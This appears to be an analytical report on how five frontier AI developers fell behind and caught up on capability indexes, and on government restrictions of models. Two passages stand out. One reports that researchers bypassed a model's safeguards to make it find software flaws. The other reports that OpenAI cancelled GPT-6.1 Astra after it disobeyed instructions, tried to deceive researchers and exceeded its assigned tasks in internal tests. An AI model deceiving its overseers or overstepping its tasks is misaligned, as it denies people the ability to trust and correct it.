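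Like task length, the ECI has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues note that the general capability scale behind it rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power. Two developers whose computing power grows at different rates would move further apart on this scale. Convergence on an ordinary benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of who could lead the ECI.

Even a very small difference can be valuable when only rank counts. If a government gives a contract to the highest-scoring model, the better-funded developer may win every time. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that a leader may keep its best methods secret, which would slow its rivals, and that gaps can widen for years before they close. But a leader can keep outspending its rivals only if better models bring in enough revenue. Diminishing returns therefore favour structural parity more clearly where customers need only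 a good enough model than where they pay for the best.

### Copying and AI-assisted research

A developer can narrow a rival's lead by training on the answers of the rival's public model. Vipra and Korinek mention the early example of Alpaca, an open model trained on a closed model's outputs. Jovanovic and MacDonald call the spread of technology an "equalizer" because large differences between firms prompt the laggards to imitate. But copying alone cannot produce a change of lead, since it brings the follower at most to the level of a model the leader has already released. To take the lead, the follower must add its own improvements before the leader's next release. A leader can limit copying by keeping its strongest model private.

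AI-assisted research could have the opposite effect. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one, as long as further progress does not become too difficult. Even a small advantage would add up. If the follower started one month behind on a six-month cycle and the leader then improved 10% faster, the follower could no longer take the lead after about 20 months. Whitfill points out that followers can use the leader's public model, but this only partly offsets the advantage, because the leader may have a better model internally.

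### Predictions that separate the two explanations

When a developer recovers during an investment boom, either plentiful money or the spread of knowledge could explain it, so recoveries on ordinary budgets are more informative. If costs outgrow the market, the fourth and fifth developers may leave while the remaining two or three stay close for lasting reasons. Parity can therefore be structural even if some of the five leave, but those that remain must be able to recover from a setback.

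| Evidence | Prediction of structural parity | Prediction of temporary conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of recovery | Most developers that fall behind return within a few release cycles, in good times and bad | Developers recover during the boom but not after it |
| Means of recovery | Hiring, shared methods and copying are enough | Recovery requires exceptional spending by a rich owner or investors |
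| Exits | New companies replace those that leave, or the survivors stay close | Companies leave when funding tightens, and one survivor pulls ahead |
| Computing power | Developers with much less than the leader keep up | Lags grow soon after a developer loses access to chips |
| Money | Developers stay close when they have to pay for research from revenue | Developers stay close only while outside money covers their losses |

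## Company histories: falling behind and catching up

All five developers have fallen behind since 2023, and each has caught up at least partly. OpenAI has never been out of first place on the ECI for more than three months at a time. Meta spent more than 15 months outside the group of near-peers and built a new laboratory to get back in. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, stopped competing after one generation of competitive models. The companies funded their attempts to catch up in different ways, which affects how many of them could recover again once the investment boom ends.

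### OpenAI: short absences from the top

OpenAI led alone for a year, and its head start was longer than the release dates show. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before release. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024, 18 months after that training ended.

OpenAI kept its next long lead despite losing senior staff. In September 2024 Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, and Barret Zoph, its head of post-training, announced on the same day that they were leaving. Post-training is the stage that makes a raw model safer and easier to use. Kahn cited reports of upheaval in that team, where some researchers asked for transfers. OpenAI still led the ECI until the end of March 2025. It had released its first reasoning models two weeks before the departures, so it had already done most of the work that kept it ahead.

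After Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of projects such as advertising. Google's models were gaining users as well as benchmark points, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Twenty-three days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, OpenAI regained the ECI lead with GPT-5.2 Pro.

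No company can plan and train a leading model in 23 days, so OpenAI must already have been well into developing GPT-5.2. The alarm may have brought the release forward, but it cannot have closed a real technical gap. OpenAI did have technical problems around that time with pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) refer to these problems, which they believed OpenAI had overcome by July 2026.

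In spring 2026 OpenAI lost ground with customers and news coverage described a change of leader, but OpenAI's models still led the ECI. Axios reported in April that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, and that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. OpenAI lost first place on the ECI only in June, to Claude Fable 5, and regained it 86 days later with GPT-6 Astra. That was its longest period out of first place so far, compared with 84 days in the summer of 2024.

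### Google: two slumps and two returns

Google's weak start in 2023 came more from caution than from ignorance. According to Kan and colleagues, DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google did not allow its release for fear of disrupting its main business. Google responded to ChatGPT's success in late 2022 by declaring a "code red" and releasing its own chatbot, Bard, which did poorly with voters on Arena. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, so that its researchers and computing power were no longer split between two laboratories.

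The merged laboratory needed almost two years to take the lead. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro set records in benchmarks and human votes in March 2025, and that Google would build reasoning into all its later models. Google led again with Gemini 3 Pro in November. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that in February 2026 its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on that index and cost less than half as much to run.

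Google then released no larger model for more than seven months. In May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but Google missed that date and another in mid-July. eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target* cites a Bloomberg report that Google renewed the model's training data in late June and found the results disappointing. By early September, Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index (Fortune, 2026). Google's lag on the ECI reached eight months in August.

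People inside and outside the company offered several explanations:

- Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had neglected coding. One of them traced the mistake to summer 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating ChatGPT as a chatbot.
- Current and former employees blamed poor morale in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Some connected it with an April contract that let the US military use Google's models, others with the strain of being behind.
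- Kan and colleagues blamed a slow, bureaucratic culture and Google's decision to sell large amounts of computing power to DeepMind's competitors.

Google disputed the account of its morale and told Axios that fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year earlier. But the people who left were unusually senior. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of the Gemini project, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. On 5 August, Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took over the daily work. The same day, chief scientist Jeff Dean and three other prominent researchers announced that they were leaving to start a company. Outsiders saw the changes as a bad sign, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), though Google denied that the two announcements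 were linked.

Two days later Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's odds of having the best model again "have dropped to zero". They considered whether new managers might improve those odds, but thought the culture would stay the same.

Google announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and confirmed that it had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro. Argon scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). At first, only selected cybersecurity partners could use Argon. Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 13 October (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index with 59 points on 28 October, 82 days after the forecast (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

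Carbon's first place does not count as a change of lead among public models, because Google again released the model only to selected users at first. The public could use Carbon from 10 November, the week in which Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. Kan and colleagues, who had dismissed Google as a contender in August, could also cite their own test of professional work, GDPx, on which Google's best model came only fifth in November. Even so, Google was close to the lead by autumn.

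The neglect of coding is the best-supported explanation. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 4%, Argon 57% and GPT-6 Astra 59%. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that by 18 November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon led Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 by a point on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

The change of management explains much less. Before Hassabis stepped aside, Google had already said that it was training Gemini 4, and it announced Argon only 56 days afterwards. A bureaucratic culture doesn't explain such quick changes well either, since Google presumably had much the same culture when it led in November 2025, slumped in August 2026 and recovered in October. The departures may still do harm, but it would show more clearly in the generation after Gemini 4, because the people who left in summer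 had probably contributed to the early work on Gemini 4.

### Anthropic: strong in coding before it led overall

Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4 and then stayed behind for almost a year. Its founders had worked on earlier GPT models at OpenAI, so they started with much of the relevant knowledge. Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led through that summer.

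OpenAI's reasoning models ended that lead on 12 September 2024, and Anthropic did not have the top ECI score again until 9 June 2026, almost 21 months later. From January 2025 onwards, however, it was more than six months behind for only 38 days, in October and November 2025. Its models were also better at software than their general scores suggested, and customers ended up spending the most on software.

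The main product was Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write, run and correct code on a user's computer. By July 2026 it accounted for more than 7% of all code changes submitted to GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Bu Shuqing cites this figure in *Meta AI expected to overtake Google within half a year* and credits Claude Code with more than tripling Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Axios reported that Anthropic reached its full-year revenue target eight months early.

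This revenue probably came too late to pay for most of the work on Fable 5, which was ready by June, so Anthropic must have relied heavily on investors. The revenue made it easier to attract more investors. Coding may also have helped Anthropic's research directly, because its staff use Claude to write most of their code.

In September 2025, Elon Musk wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". In July 2026, he called the company "obviously currently the leader in AI" and said that no other company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

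Musk was a competitor with little reason to flatter Anthropic, but "obviously" was too strong for its public models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the same week and came within a point of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. On the ECI, Fable 5 ranked above or below GPT-5.5 Pro depending on the version of the data. Musk was also judging Claude Mythos 5, which was more restricted than Fable 5 and does not appear in rankings of public models. Anthropic's return does not depend on that summer's narrow margin, because Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the ECI in October and Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November.

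### xAI: a fast start and a merger

xAI took about two years from its founding in 2023 to come within a point of the ECI lead, with Grok 4 in July 2025. Anthropic had needed about three years to reach the top. xAI then released nothing with a clearly higher score for seven months, while OpenAI and Google each took the lead again. By mid-February 2026 it was ten months behind.

SpaceX took over xAI that month. Within weeks, Grok 4.20 brought xAI's lag back under six months, too soon for the merger to have been the cause. By late May xAI had fallen behind again. The merger more plausibly influenced Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, released in July and August. SpaceX contributed computing power and its own engineering data, and it agreed to buy Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, for $60 billion, according to Axios.

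xAI's recovery brought it much closer to the lead on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI. Grok 4.6 did particularly well on a test of automating office work across several programs, where Artificial Analysis gave it 66.7%, against 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Musk predicted in August that the next version, Grok 4.7, would beat every model then available. It was in use by late October but did not lead the Artificial Analysis index, where rivals had moved ahead with new models. xAI has come close to the frontier several times but has not yet stayed there for a full year.

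### Meta: a failed model and a new laboratory

Meta fell further than any of the others. In July 2024 Llama 3.1-405B was about a point behind the best public model. Meta dropped out of the near-peers that December, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not bring it back. The dispute over the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena added to the embarrassment, but the model's low scores elsewhere were the greater problem.

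Mark Zuckerberg replaced much of Meta's AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit recruited researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other rivals with very large offers. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had raised some researchers' pay while Meta was bidding for them. Meta also moved 3,000 engineers to building practice tasks on which its models could learn by trial and error, according to Bu.

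The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after Wang's arrival. The release made Meta a near-peer, but for only 41 days, because its rivals kept advancing while it prepared the next version.

In July SemiAnalysis predicted that Meta would overtake Google within six months. It argued that Meta's rate of improvement mattered more than its current scores, and that continued spending might permanently shut Google out of the leading group. On the Artificial Analysis index, Meta was ahead of Google in July and again in early September, after the release of Muse Spark 1.3. But by mid-November Google was 16 points ahead of Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest model on that index.

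Meta did keep an advantage over Google in long office projects. In late October, Artificial Analysis rated Muse Wonder above Gemini 4 Carbon, by 1,659 points to 1,609, on AA-Briefcase, its test of such work. Grok 4.7 also scored higher than Carbon on that test. Meta and xAI had thus recovered enough to beat Google's best model on a demanding test, though not across a broad range of tests.

### Companies that left and companies that arrived

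Inflection AI stopped competing at the frontier despite having raised a large sum of money and trained a good model. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started the company with two partners in 2022, and it raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said nearly matched GPT-4 with only 40% as much computing power in training. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff. The remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses.

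Inflection was about a year behind when it gave up, no further behind than Google or Meta had been a few months earlier. It evidently knew how to train a good model, but it had few paying customers and no profitable parent company, and its next generation of models would cost much more. This fits Korinek and Vipra's view that rising costs pushed smaller developers into such deals.

Amazon hired the founders of Adept a few months later, and Google did the same with Character.ai. The second deal brought back Shazeer, who had left Google to start Character.ai. He helped run the Gemini project and then moved to OpenAI, so one leading researcher worked for three developers in less than two years. When a small developer stops competing, its knowledge tends to pass to a larger one. This reduces the number of rivals but helps the remaining ones stay close to each other.

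Thinking Machines is the best-known American newcomer. In October 2024, Kahn mentioned reports that Murati was trying to recruit OpenAI staff. Murati founded the company in early 2025, and investors gave it $2 billion within months. In November 2026 it released Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model that scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

A small model doesn't reliably show the best that a company can build. But in July, Thinking Machines was not among the six developers that Artificial Analysis counted above 50 points, while xAI at a similar age had already become a near-peer with Grok 3. This is a reason not to treat xAI's quick rise as typical of well-funded newcomers.

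More researchers have since followed Murati's example. Kan and colleagues describe a pattern in which prominent scientists leave Google, raise billions from investors that include Google's venture fund, and spend the money on chips in Google's data centres. David Silver set the pattern in November 2025 with Ineffable Intelligence, and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop follows it. These companies are too young to count as successes or failures. They could replace a developer that drops out, but they depend on the same investors and suppliers as the established ones.

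The newcomers that reached the top group were Chinese. On the Artificial Analysis index, Z AI passed 50 points in mid-June 2026 and Moonshot in July, within weeks of xAI and Meta. Neither Z AI nor Moonshot has backers as rich as Meta's or SpaceX's. Their lead over Google was temporary, and some of their strength may come from tuning models to public tests, but their results are good evidence that the knowledge needed to get close to the leaders is available outside the five American companies.

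### The setbacks compared

The next table lists the main periods since 2023 in which one of the five was more than six months behind on the ECI, leaving out a few shorter gaps between releases. For comparison, it also includes the case of Inflection and OpenAI's longest absence from first place, during which OpenAI was never more than six months behind. The lags for the five come from the September data.

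| Developer | Period | Longest lag, months | Main response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 to February 2024 | 11.5 | New model generation, Claude 3 | Took the lead |
| Google | 2023 to mid-2024 | At least 9.6 | Merger of two laboratories | Near-peer by July 2024, first lead in March 2025 |
| Meta | 2023 to mid-2024 | At least 9.6 | Larger open-weight models | Near-peer by July 2024 |
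| Meta | December 2024 to April 2026 | 18.8 | New laboratory, costly hiring | Near-peer for 41 days |
| xAI | October 2025 to February 2026 | 10.1 | New model, Grok 4.20 | Near-peer until May 2026 |
| Anthropic | October to November 2025 | 7.3 | Next model, Claude Opus 4.5 | Near-peer from then on, lead in June 2026 |
| Google | October to November 2025 | 7.1 | Next model, Gemini 3 Pro | Took the lead |
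| Meta | From May 2026 | At least 7.7 | New versions of Muse Spark | Still 6.8 months behind on 1 September |
| xAI | From May 2026 | At least 7.7 | New models, resources from SpaceX | Still 6.8 months behind on 1 September |
| Google | June to August 2026 | 8.0 | Larger model, new management | Lag under two months by late October |
| OpenAI | June to September 2026 | 2.8 | Next model, GPT-6 Astra | Regained the lead |
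| Inflection | 2023 to March 2024 | About 12 | Microsoft hired most of the staff | Left the race |

Several of these setbacks were gaps between releases. In October 2025 Anthropic and Google fell more than six months behind the leader at the same time. Both were back within six months of it in 38 days or less because their next models were nearly ready, and neither needed a new strategy. Counting such cases as recoveries overstates the industry's resilience, since the companies' technology may never have been far behind.

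Meta's second setback was different because its next release, Llama 4, did not close the gap, and Meta had to replace the organisation that built it. Google's slump in 2026 was between these two kinds of setback. Gemini 3.5 Pro never became good enough to release, but the next generation was already in training and closed most of the gap.

Some recoveries have also lasted longer than others. Anthropic and OpenAI have been close to the lead since November 2025, while Meta and xAI slipped back within about three months of returning. Google's latest recovery is too recent to judge. A developer that can match a rival's last model but not its rate of progress will be a near-peer only briefly, as Meta and xAI have been on the ECI so far.

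### Knowledge or a willing owner

If catching up mainly requires knowledge that any well-funded developer can obtain, a company that falls behind should recover whoever owns it. But if it requires an owner willing to lose billions, the number of close rivals depends on how long a few owners will accept such losses.

Knowledge spread quickly in these cases. Google matched OpenAI's reasoning models in about six months without OpenAI's help. Researchers took their knowledge from OpenAI to Anthropic and Thinking Machines, and from Google to OpenAI and Anthropic. Kan and colleagues point out that one former Google employee joined OpenAI in 2024 and later took charge of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code. Chinese developers reached the top group with little access to this labour market.

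Meta's recovery also relied on knowledge from rivals, but Meta had to buy it. The stake in Scale AI alone cost more than ten times what Inflection had raised in 2023, at a time when Meta's models earned little directly. Shareholders at an ordinary company might have refused, but Meta's could not stop Zuckerberg because he holds a majority of the votes. Musk's control of SpaceX gave xAI similar protection. The investment strategist Sonali Basak, speaking to Axios, wondered whether the advances would help the core businesses that had paid for them. If they do not, Zuckerberg and Musk will have less reason to finance a third attempt.

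But money did not prevent the setbacks. Meta could afford almost anything when Llama 4 failed, and Google was spending more than ever on AI when it had to abandon Gemini 3.5 Pro. Both seem to have chosen the wrong priorities or lacked the right people. A rich owner gives a developer more attempts, which matters most when a single failure would otherwise end its funding. Inflection, which did not have a rich owner, never made a second attempt.

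Anthropic is the strongest example of a developer recovering without a rich parent company. It has twice been more than six months behind and both times returned to lead the ECI. It still needed billions from investors, including Google and Amazon. OpenAI has relied even more on outside money. According to Bu, SemiAnalysis estimated in July 2026 that OpenAI's operating losses were about as large as its revenue, while it expected Anthropic to make an operating profit in the third quarter. No developer has yet fallen far behind and recovered on the revenue from its own models.

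Google paid for its recovery out of a profitable business, but it too had to accept lower returns for a time. Its free cash flow, the money left after investment, turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, as Axios reported during the slump. Unlike pure AI companies, Google can use its models in search, office software and its cloud business. This gives it another reason to continue, and less need than OpenAI and Anthropic to fight for first place. Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well overall even without the best model.

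On balance, developers can catch up because they have access to the necessary knowledge, but only those with enough money get the chance. The evidence for structural parity is strongest for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have repeatedly caught up with different managers, products and sources of funds. Meta and xAI have depended more on an owner willing to spend before seeing any return.

### What five cases cannot show

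Five survivors are too few to show how likely a developer is to recover. If each had a 45% chance of dropping out for good between 2023 and 2026, all five would still have survived about one time in 20, because 0.55^5 is about 0.05. The failure rate could therefore have been quite high, even before counting companies such as Inflection.

The choice of companies makes the problem worse for the early years, because a list drawn up in 2026 omits companies that had already left the race. It matters less for the later years, because Kahn named the same five in October 2024, before Llama 4 failed and before Google's latest slump, and none of them has dropped out since.

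The cases are also not independent. The developers hire one another's staff, and Anthropic rents chips from Google. OpenAI, Anthropic and the newcomers compete for many of the same investors. A fall in AI funding could hit several of them in the same month, so five recoveries during one investment boom are weaker evidence than five at different times would be.

The reasons companies fell behind or caught up are less certain than the dates. Much of the evidence about Google comes from unnamed employees who spoke during its worst months, when any weakness could seem to explain its problems. If Gemini 3.5 Pro had succeeded, journalists might have praised the same company for its long hours and cooperation between teams. OpenAI and Anthropic have had fewer public failures, so less is known about which of their habits helped.

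Finally, the leaders these companies were chasing still depended mainly on human researchers for ideas. Meta took ten months to build a laboratory and release Muse Spark, and in that time the frontier advanced by about a year's worth of ordinary progress. If AI research became several times faster at the leading company, a follower that took just as long to reorganise would face a much larger gap afterwards.

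## Restraints on the leaders: government action and delayed releases

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its best public model for 19 days, and officials had OpenAI hold back its next model for 13 days. No rival released a better model during these restrictions. Three months later OpenAI cancelled a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. Both Anthropic and Google gained on OpenAI in October, but with models they must have begun well before the cancellation.

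### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic at first gave only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos technology because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June it released a new model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safety filters, and to trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer filters.

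Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either form, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws.

Anthropic tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that they could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result was correct, officials were holding the leader to a stricter standard than its rivals, whose models stayed on sale. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying that standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

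| Date | Event | Best model the public could use (ECI) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 (162.48) |
| 12 June | Export controls; Anthropic suspends both | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.71) |
| 26 June | Officials clear Mythos 5 for some US organisations; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to selected partners | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls | GPT-5.5 Pro |
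| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | Fable 5 |

The earlier count of days in the lead starts at a model's release and ignores withdrawals. If it included only models that people could use, OpenAI would have led again from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic's days in the lead would fall from 84 to 65, and the leading developer would have changed 11 times by September instead of nine. A government decision would account for both extra changes. In the July version of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 anyway, so on those scores the suspension did not change which model was first.

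No other American developer took advantage of the suspension. The strongest new rival model in Epoch AI's data for those 19 days, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z AI, scored more than ten points below Fable 5. Google had planned a larger model for June but did not have one good enough to release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the end of the suspension as a return to the status quo of two weeks earlier.

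A suspension of 19 days could hardly have had a large effect. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 19 days of progress is about 0.7 points, far less than the error range of any top model's score. The ban on foreign employees could have done more lasting harm, because it kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from using the company's best model. Anthropic still released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, though both were probably close to completion when the order came.

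### The delay to GPT-5.6

Officials soon held back Anthropic's main rival too. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the White House made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

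If officials hold back every model that reaches a certain level, the leader waits first and each follower waits when its own model reaches that level. Equal waits leave the gap between their release dates unchanged. In this case the waits differed by only six days, so they did little to help either company catch the other.

The release of GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models. Sol was 1.4 points behind Fable 5 on the ECI, whereas GPT-5.5 had been 3.8 points behind. GPT-5.5 Pro, however, was already closer to Fable 5 than Sol was. The restrictions on Anthropic do not explain the improvement, because one tester quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) had been using the model for months, and OpenAI began discussing its release with officials before the order against Anthropic.

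xAI and Meta released new models in the same week, which cut their lags from about 7.6 months to 6.9. They too must have done most of the work before 12 June.

### OpenAI's cancelled model

By August some observers saw an informal slowdown at the frontier. Siegler (2026) reported in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that OpenAI was pausing development of its most advanced models while it checked whether they behaved as intended. Siegler also mentioned less flattering explanations, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to spend less before a stock market listing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and took back first place on the ECI.

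OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

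Rivals did gain on OpenAI in the following weeks. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the cancellation, and by 23 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had matched GPT-6 Astra on the ECI. Google could not have built Argon in two days, and Anthropic is unlikely to have built Opus 5.5 in under four weeks.

The cancellation may still have kept OpenAI from leading alone. GPT-6 Astra was level with Opus 5.5, so even a slightly better GPT-6.1 would have put OpenAI ahead. The October tie was partly a result of OpenAI's caution, so the scores are weaker evidence of Anthropic's strength than they appear.

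OpenAI lost little time by cancelling a model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, at most 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Between April 2025 and April 2026 it had replaced its best model every 28 to 65 days, so this interval was at most 10 days longer than the longest in that period. A developer with several models in preparation can evidently cancel one and stay near the lead.

In both episodes, rivals were already working on their next models before the restraint began. The release dates cannot show whether they rushed out a finished model, used the extra time to improve it, or kept to their plans. A clearer test would need a restraint of many months on only one developer, and a record of what its rivals had already built. Both episodes fall far short of this, so they are weak evidence about structural parity. They do show that short interruptions can change the order of public models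 even when the companies' ability to build them stays the same.

### Government vetting before release

An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. By August, Siegler reported, the White House was working on a plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test such models across the industry.

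Anthropic's promise of early access covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. If a rule used the same threshold, the leader would often have to wait and a follower might not. In the release-timing model with a six-month cycle, a follower can take the lead if its technology is less than three months behind. A one-month wait would raise that limit to four months if it applied only to the leader, but would leave it at three if it applied to both companies.

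Vetting would probably not delay Chinese releases at all. If every American release had come 30 days later, Moonshot's lag on 1 September would have been about 4.9 months instead of 5.9. So vetting could raise the number of close rivals worldwide even if it did not change the order of the American companies.

The length of the wait would also depend on officials. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose its controls on Anthropic. OpenAI accepted the limited preview of GPT-5.6 but did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

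### A wait before models build their successors

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

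The median leading model has held first place on the ECI for about seven weeks, less than even the shorter wait. After GPT-4, a better public model arrived within 60 days in 12 of 17 cases and within 90 days in 15. A leading model would therefore often be overtaken before its developer could use it for research. But the wait restricts only internal use, so the developer could sell the model from the first day and would not lose any time in the lead by waiting.

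Followers would benefit later, because the leader would make slower progress on its next model. In the earlier example of AI-assisted research, a leader that improved 10% faster was out of the follower's reach after about 20 months. Suppose the whole advantage comes from the leader's newest internal model, and a new one arrives every six months. A 60-day wait would remove a third of the advantage, so the leader would still get out of reach, but after about 30 months. A 90-day wait would halve the advantage and extend the time to about 40 months.

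The rule's effect would depend largely on what counts as a much stronger model. Several leading models beat their predecessors by less than half a point, and a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Outsiders also cannot tell from public scores which model a company's researchers are using, so the rule would rely on the evaluators inside the company.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the example above, a 14-day wait would give the follower less than two extra months. The training delay is a larger sacrifice, since six weeks of progress equal about 1.6 points on the ECI, more than the median margin of 1.2 points by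 which rivals have taken the lead from OpenAI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. This fits his earlier fear of an alliance between corporate and state power. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told both companies to slow down voluntarily if they were worried, so he does not object to a slower pace as such. It adds that he preferred product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to government approval.

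Some critics who want regulation share part of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that the government should regulate AI but not let Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

Responding to doubts about Anthropic's motives, Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He presents its voluntary delays as proof that it believes in the plan. He also acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it leads. Anthropic wants the rules to apply equally to every frontier developer.

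Support from competitors also counts in the plan's favour. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded well to Amodei's first proposal in September. Musk's company, xAI, was behind at the time, so he would have had little reason to welcome a rule that obviously protected Anthropic from it. Their support does less to answer the worry about newcomers, since all the established companies might gain from keeping them out.

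Rules that apply equally to all companies can still burden small ones more. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. To settle the dispute with the government, it also promised dedicated staff, computing power for official tests and round-the-clock monitoring. In the earlier example based on Sutton's theory, an industry earning 90 a year could support nine companies that each spent 10 to stay at the frontier. If compliance cost each company an extra 5, the industry could support only six, but if it cost an extra 0.5, the industry could support eight.

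Good access to officials may also help a company, though the evidence from June is mixed. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 directly with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order. But Anthropic had been working with officials on the new testing policy since April, and the government still restricted its model with immediate effect.

For the five American developers, which already spend billions, compliance is probably a small part of the cost of competing. It would be a greater burden for a company such as Thinking Machines, which has yet to reach the frontier. Such rules are therefore more likely to reduce the number of potential new rivals than to drive out the present ones.

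## Resources: computing power, money and staff

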